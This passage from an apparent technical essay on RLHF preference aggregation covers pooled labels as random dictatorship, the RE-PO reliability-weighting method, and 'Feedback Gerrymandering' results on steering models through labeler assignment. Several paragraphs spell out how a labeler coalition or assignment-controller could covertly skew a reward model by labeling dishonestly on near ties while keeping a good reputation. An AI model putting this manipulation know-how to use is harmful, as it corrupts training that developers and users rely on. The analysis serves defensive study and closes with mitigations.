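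Pooled RLHF can behave similarly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, averaged over questions, a model fitted to pooled labels has the same effect as asking a randomly chosen labeler to answer each question. This holds if the system faces the same mix of questions as in training and produces responses in proportion to their fitted chances of being preferred. The second condition corresponds to β = 1 in the earlier table. Developers typically optimize much more strongly, which makes the results sensitive to near ties again.

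Random dictatorship also has the drawback of ignoring how much people care. If a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, it will usually follow the majority. In the worst case, it achieves almost none of the possible benefit, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and the chatbot responses in Community Alignment.

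### Weighting labelers by estimated reliability

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates how reliable each labeler is while training the language model. It can be added to direct preference optimization and similar methods. Let p be the current model's estimate of the chance that the response a labeler chose is truly better, and let η be that labeler's estimated reliability. The confidence in the label is

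w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then counts the label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w, so if w is below one half, the label counts mostly against the response that the labeler chose. The labeler's new reliability is the average confidence in all their labels, and the process repeats.

This works well against switched labels on consensus comparisons. If a labeler with reliability 0.9 chooses a response that the model gives a 5 percent chance of being better, w is 0.32. In one real example, the label favored a response that gave the right answer and then rambled through unrelated problems. RE-PO gave that label a confidence of 0.037.

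But the method assumes that each comparison has one true answer, so it can treat honest disagreement as error. Suppose half of a labeler's choices concern quality, and the model gives those choices a 90 percent chance of being right. The other half concern a disputed value on which the labeler is in the minority, and the model gives those a 20 percent chance. If the model stays fixed, the labeler's reliability settles at about 0.60 and w for the disputed labels is about 0.28, so nearly three quarters of each disputed label's weight goes to the other side. The method would give the same weights to a coalition member who reported the same labels dishonestly.

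On an evenly split comparison, p is one half and w equals η, so the formula gives no reason to doubt either side. Coalition members can therefore keep a good reputation by labeling quality honestly and labeling dishonestly only on near ties.

RE-PO's reliability updates could even help a small coalition. Suppose two equal camps label only one dispute, and each person always takes the same side. RE-PO's statistical model then fits best if it assumes that one camp is always right and the other always wrong. If the developer refits the model fully in each round, a slight lead for one camp makes its members look more reliable, which increases the lead. A small coalition could therefore decide which camp benefits. This follows from the formulas, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it. The effect would be weaker if the labelers also judged many uncontroversial comparisons.

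Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each labeler's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. They also tested it on MultiPref, which has 227 labelers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the procedure raised one model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent and another's from 28.8 to 31.8 percent. Most labelers received high reliability scores, but a minority consistently received low ones. The tests don't show how many of these were careless and how many disagreed with the rest. A benchmark with a single judge is also unlikely to show whether a minority's views were lost.

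### Who labels what

All these methods take as given who judges which comparison. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, asked whether someone could steer a model just by choosing who judges what, even if every judgment is honest. Suppose Alice tends to be strict about health advice and Bob about political content. If Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, both responses are more likely to be called unsafe than if they swap. Swapping doesn't change how many judgments each person makes or each response gets.

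The researchers used existing datasets in which people had judged many items, and simulated a developer who collects only a few of those judgments. An algorithm predicted each person's judgments from their past ones, then assigned people to items to push the average judgment up or down. It couldn't see the new judgments, and it had to preserve each person's workload, the number of judgments per item and any demographic quotas. The researchers then trained models on the resulting judgments and compared them with models trained on judgments from assignments that ignored people's past judgments.

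The two datasets were DICES, which contains judgments of whether chatbot responses are safe, and Road, which contains ratings of hazards in traffic videos. Every item had three judgments. The DICES results are changes in the percentage of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe, and the Road results are changes in the model's average rating on a 100-point scale.

| Test | People | Judgments per person | Change | 95% interval |
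|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, first split, upward | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES, second split, upward | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| DICES, larger release, 144 items, upward | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES, larger release, 432 items, upward | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
| Road, upward | 48 | 18 | +3.6 | 2.4 to 4.9 |
| Road, downward | 48 | 18 | −3.5 | −4.4 to −2.6 |

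The effect varied widely even between two splits of the same data, and one interval includes zero, so the 63-point jump is a poor guide to the typical effect size. These models also scored single items instead of learning from comparisons, so the numbers don't apply directly to Bradley-Terry reward models.

The algorithm needed information on what each person was strict about. On Road, the upward and downward models differed by 7.0 points on average. When the researchers shuffled each person's unusual ratings among past videos, the difference disappeared. Since everyone's workload is fixed, a person who is strict about everything adds the same total strictness wherever they are assigned.

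A theorem in the same paper applies directly to comparisons. In its smallest case, 27 people rank three responses, and the whole group prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 15 votes to 12. Each person judges one pair, and nine people judge each pair. For some sets of rankings, the person who assigns the pairs can produce any pattern of majorities, even though everyone answers honestly. This includes reversing all three majorities by six votes to three.

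Liu, Guo and Conitzer also compared reassigning people with switching labels. They posed 120 problems on DICES, most of which asked for a particular set of majorities. Reassignment could solve 91 of them. Where any change was needed, it took between one and two new assignments for each label that would otherwise be switched. If the same ratio held for a near tie, someone who controlled the assignments and could predict people's answers would need a number of reassignments on the order of the square root, and no dishonest labelers. In the worst case, though, if everyone's workload must stay fixed, reassignment can require arbitrarily more changes than switching.

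A coalition of labelers can gain more influence by choosing which comparisons to label than by recruiting members. With three labels per comparison, a coalition that holds a tenth of the labels, assigned at random, controls 2.8 percent of the comparisons. If its members can arrange to label comparisons in pairs, they control 15 percent. The difference is larger when only a few comparisons matter, as in the earlier example where ten well-chosen labels could have the same effect as 10,000 assigned at random.

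Developers can limit this by assigning items instead of letting people choose them. When a rule that ignored people's judgments fixed half of the Road assignments in advance, the difference between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points. Requiring each person to judge a set number of videos from each of several content groups also helped on Road, but a similar rule had no clear benefit on DICES. Random assignment stops a coalition from concentrating its labels where they matter most, but it doesn't reduce the coalition's share of the labels. In HH, twelve average labelers supply a tenth of the data regardless of which comparisons they are assigned.
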